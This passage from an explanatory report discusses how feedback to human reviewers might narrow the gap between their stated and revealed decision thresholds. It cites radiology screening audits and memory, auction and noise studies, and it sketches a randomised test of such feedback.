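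Randomly assigning flags to reviewers is impractical when a flag needs someone who speaks a particular language, and unsafe when an urgent case would have to wait for the assigned reviewer. The organisation can exclude these cases and randomise the rest, but the results then apply only to the randomised cases. Giving some flags to two reviewers independently would show how often the outcome depends on who reviews the flag.

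### Showing reviewers their own threshold

Every three years, auditors in Dutch breast cancer screening show each group of radiologists how many women it recalled and what share of the recalls found cancer, and recommend a change if the group misses its targets. Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance*, followed 12 groups from 2010 to 2019. The recall rate moved in the recommended direction after 17 of the 24 recommendations they could follow up. In 11 of those 17 cases, the group met the target for recall a year later.

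One group recalled so few women that the auditors told it to recall more. It did, and its cancer detection rate was higher in 2019. But auditors give advice mainly to groups with unusual results, which tend to become less unusual even without advice. Geertse and colleagues had no comparison group and don't claim that the advice caused the changes. They also lacked complete data on missed cancers. Nobody recorded the thresholds the radiologists thought they were using, so the study can't show whether any gap between stated and revealed thresholds narrowed.

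*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* has a similar limitation because it did not assign feedback at random. Among 21 radiologists, those who received feedback on their work were better at clearing healthy women and about equally good at finding cancer, but other factors may explain the difference.

Feedback about errors can move a person's criterion even when it is false. In *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, people took a memory test after some of them were told that they tended to make one kind of error. Those told that they remembered things they hadn't seen became stricter, with a criterion of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for people who got no feedback. Those told that they forgot things became more lenient, at −0.15. A manager who tells reviewers about a badly estimated gap could therefore shift their thresholds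 as easily as one who gives them a correct estimate.

*Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) uses a design closer to what the team needs. Sellers in an experimental auction each have a known cost and submit bids. In one condition, they also see the cost at which their bid would be optimal, and can compare it with their actual cost. A reviewer could similarly see her stated threshold of 10% next to the 40% that her decisions imply.

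A reviewer who is shown a gap between her stated and revealed thresholds may not believe it. *(De)Noise* (2024) predicts that some people will reject feedback about their own inconsistency because they think they are more consistent than they are. It recommends presenting the information considerately and not as criticism. The feedback should also include the margin of error, so that a reviewer whose interval runs from 16 to 44 points knows how uncertain the estimate of her gap is.

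To find out whether this works, the team could show a random half of its reviewers their own results after the study, give the other half only a general explanation of thresholds, and test everyone on new cases a month later. The team should include reviewers with small gaps, because large gaps will partly shrink by chance. It also needs to check which threshold moved. If a reviewer who stated 10% and acted at 40% now states 35% and acts at 38%, her gap has fallen from 30 points to 3, but she treats the accounts in her queue almost exactly as before.
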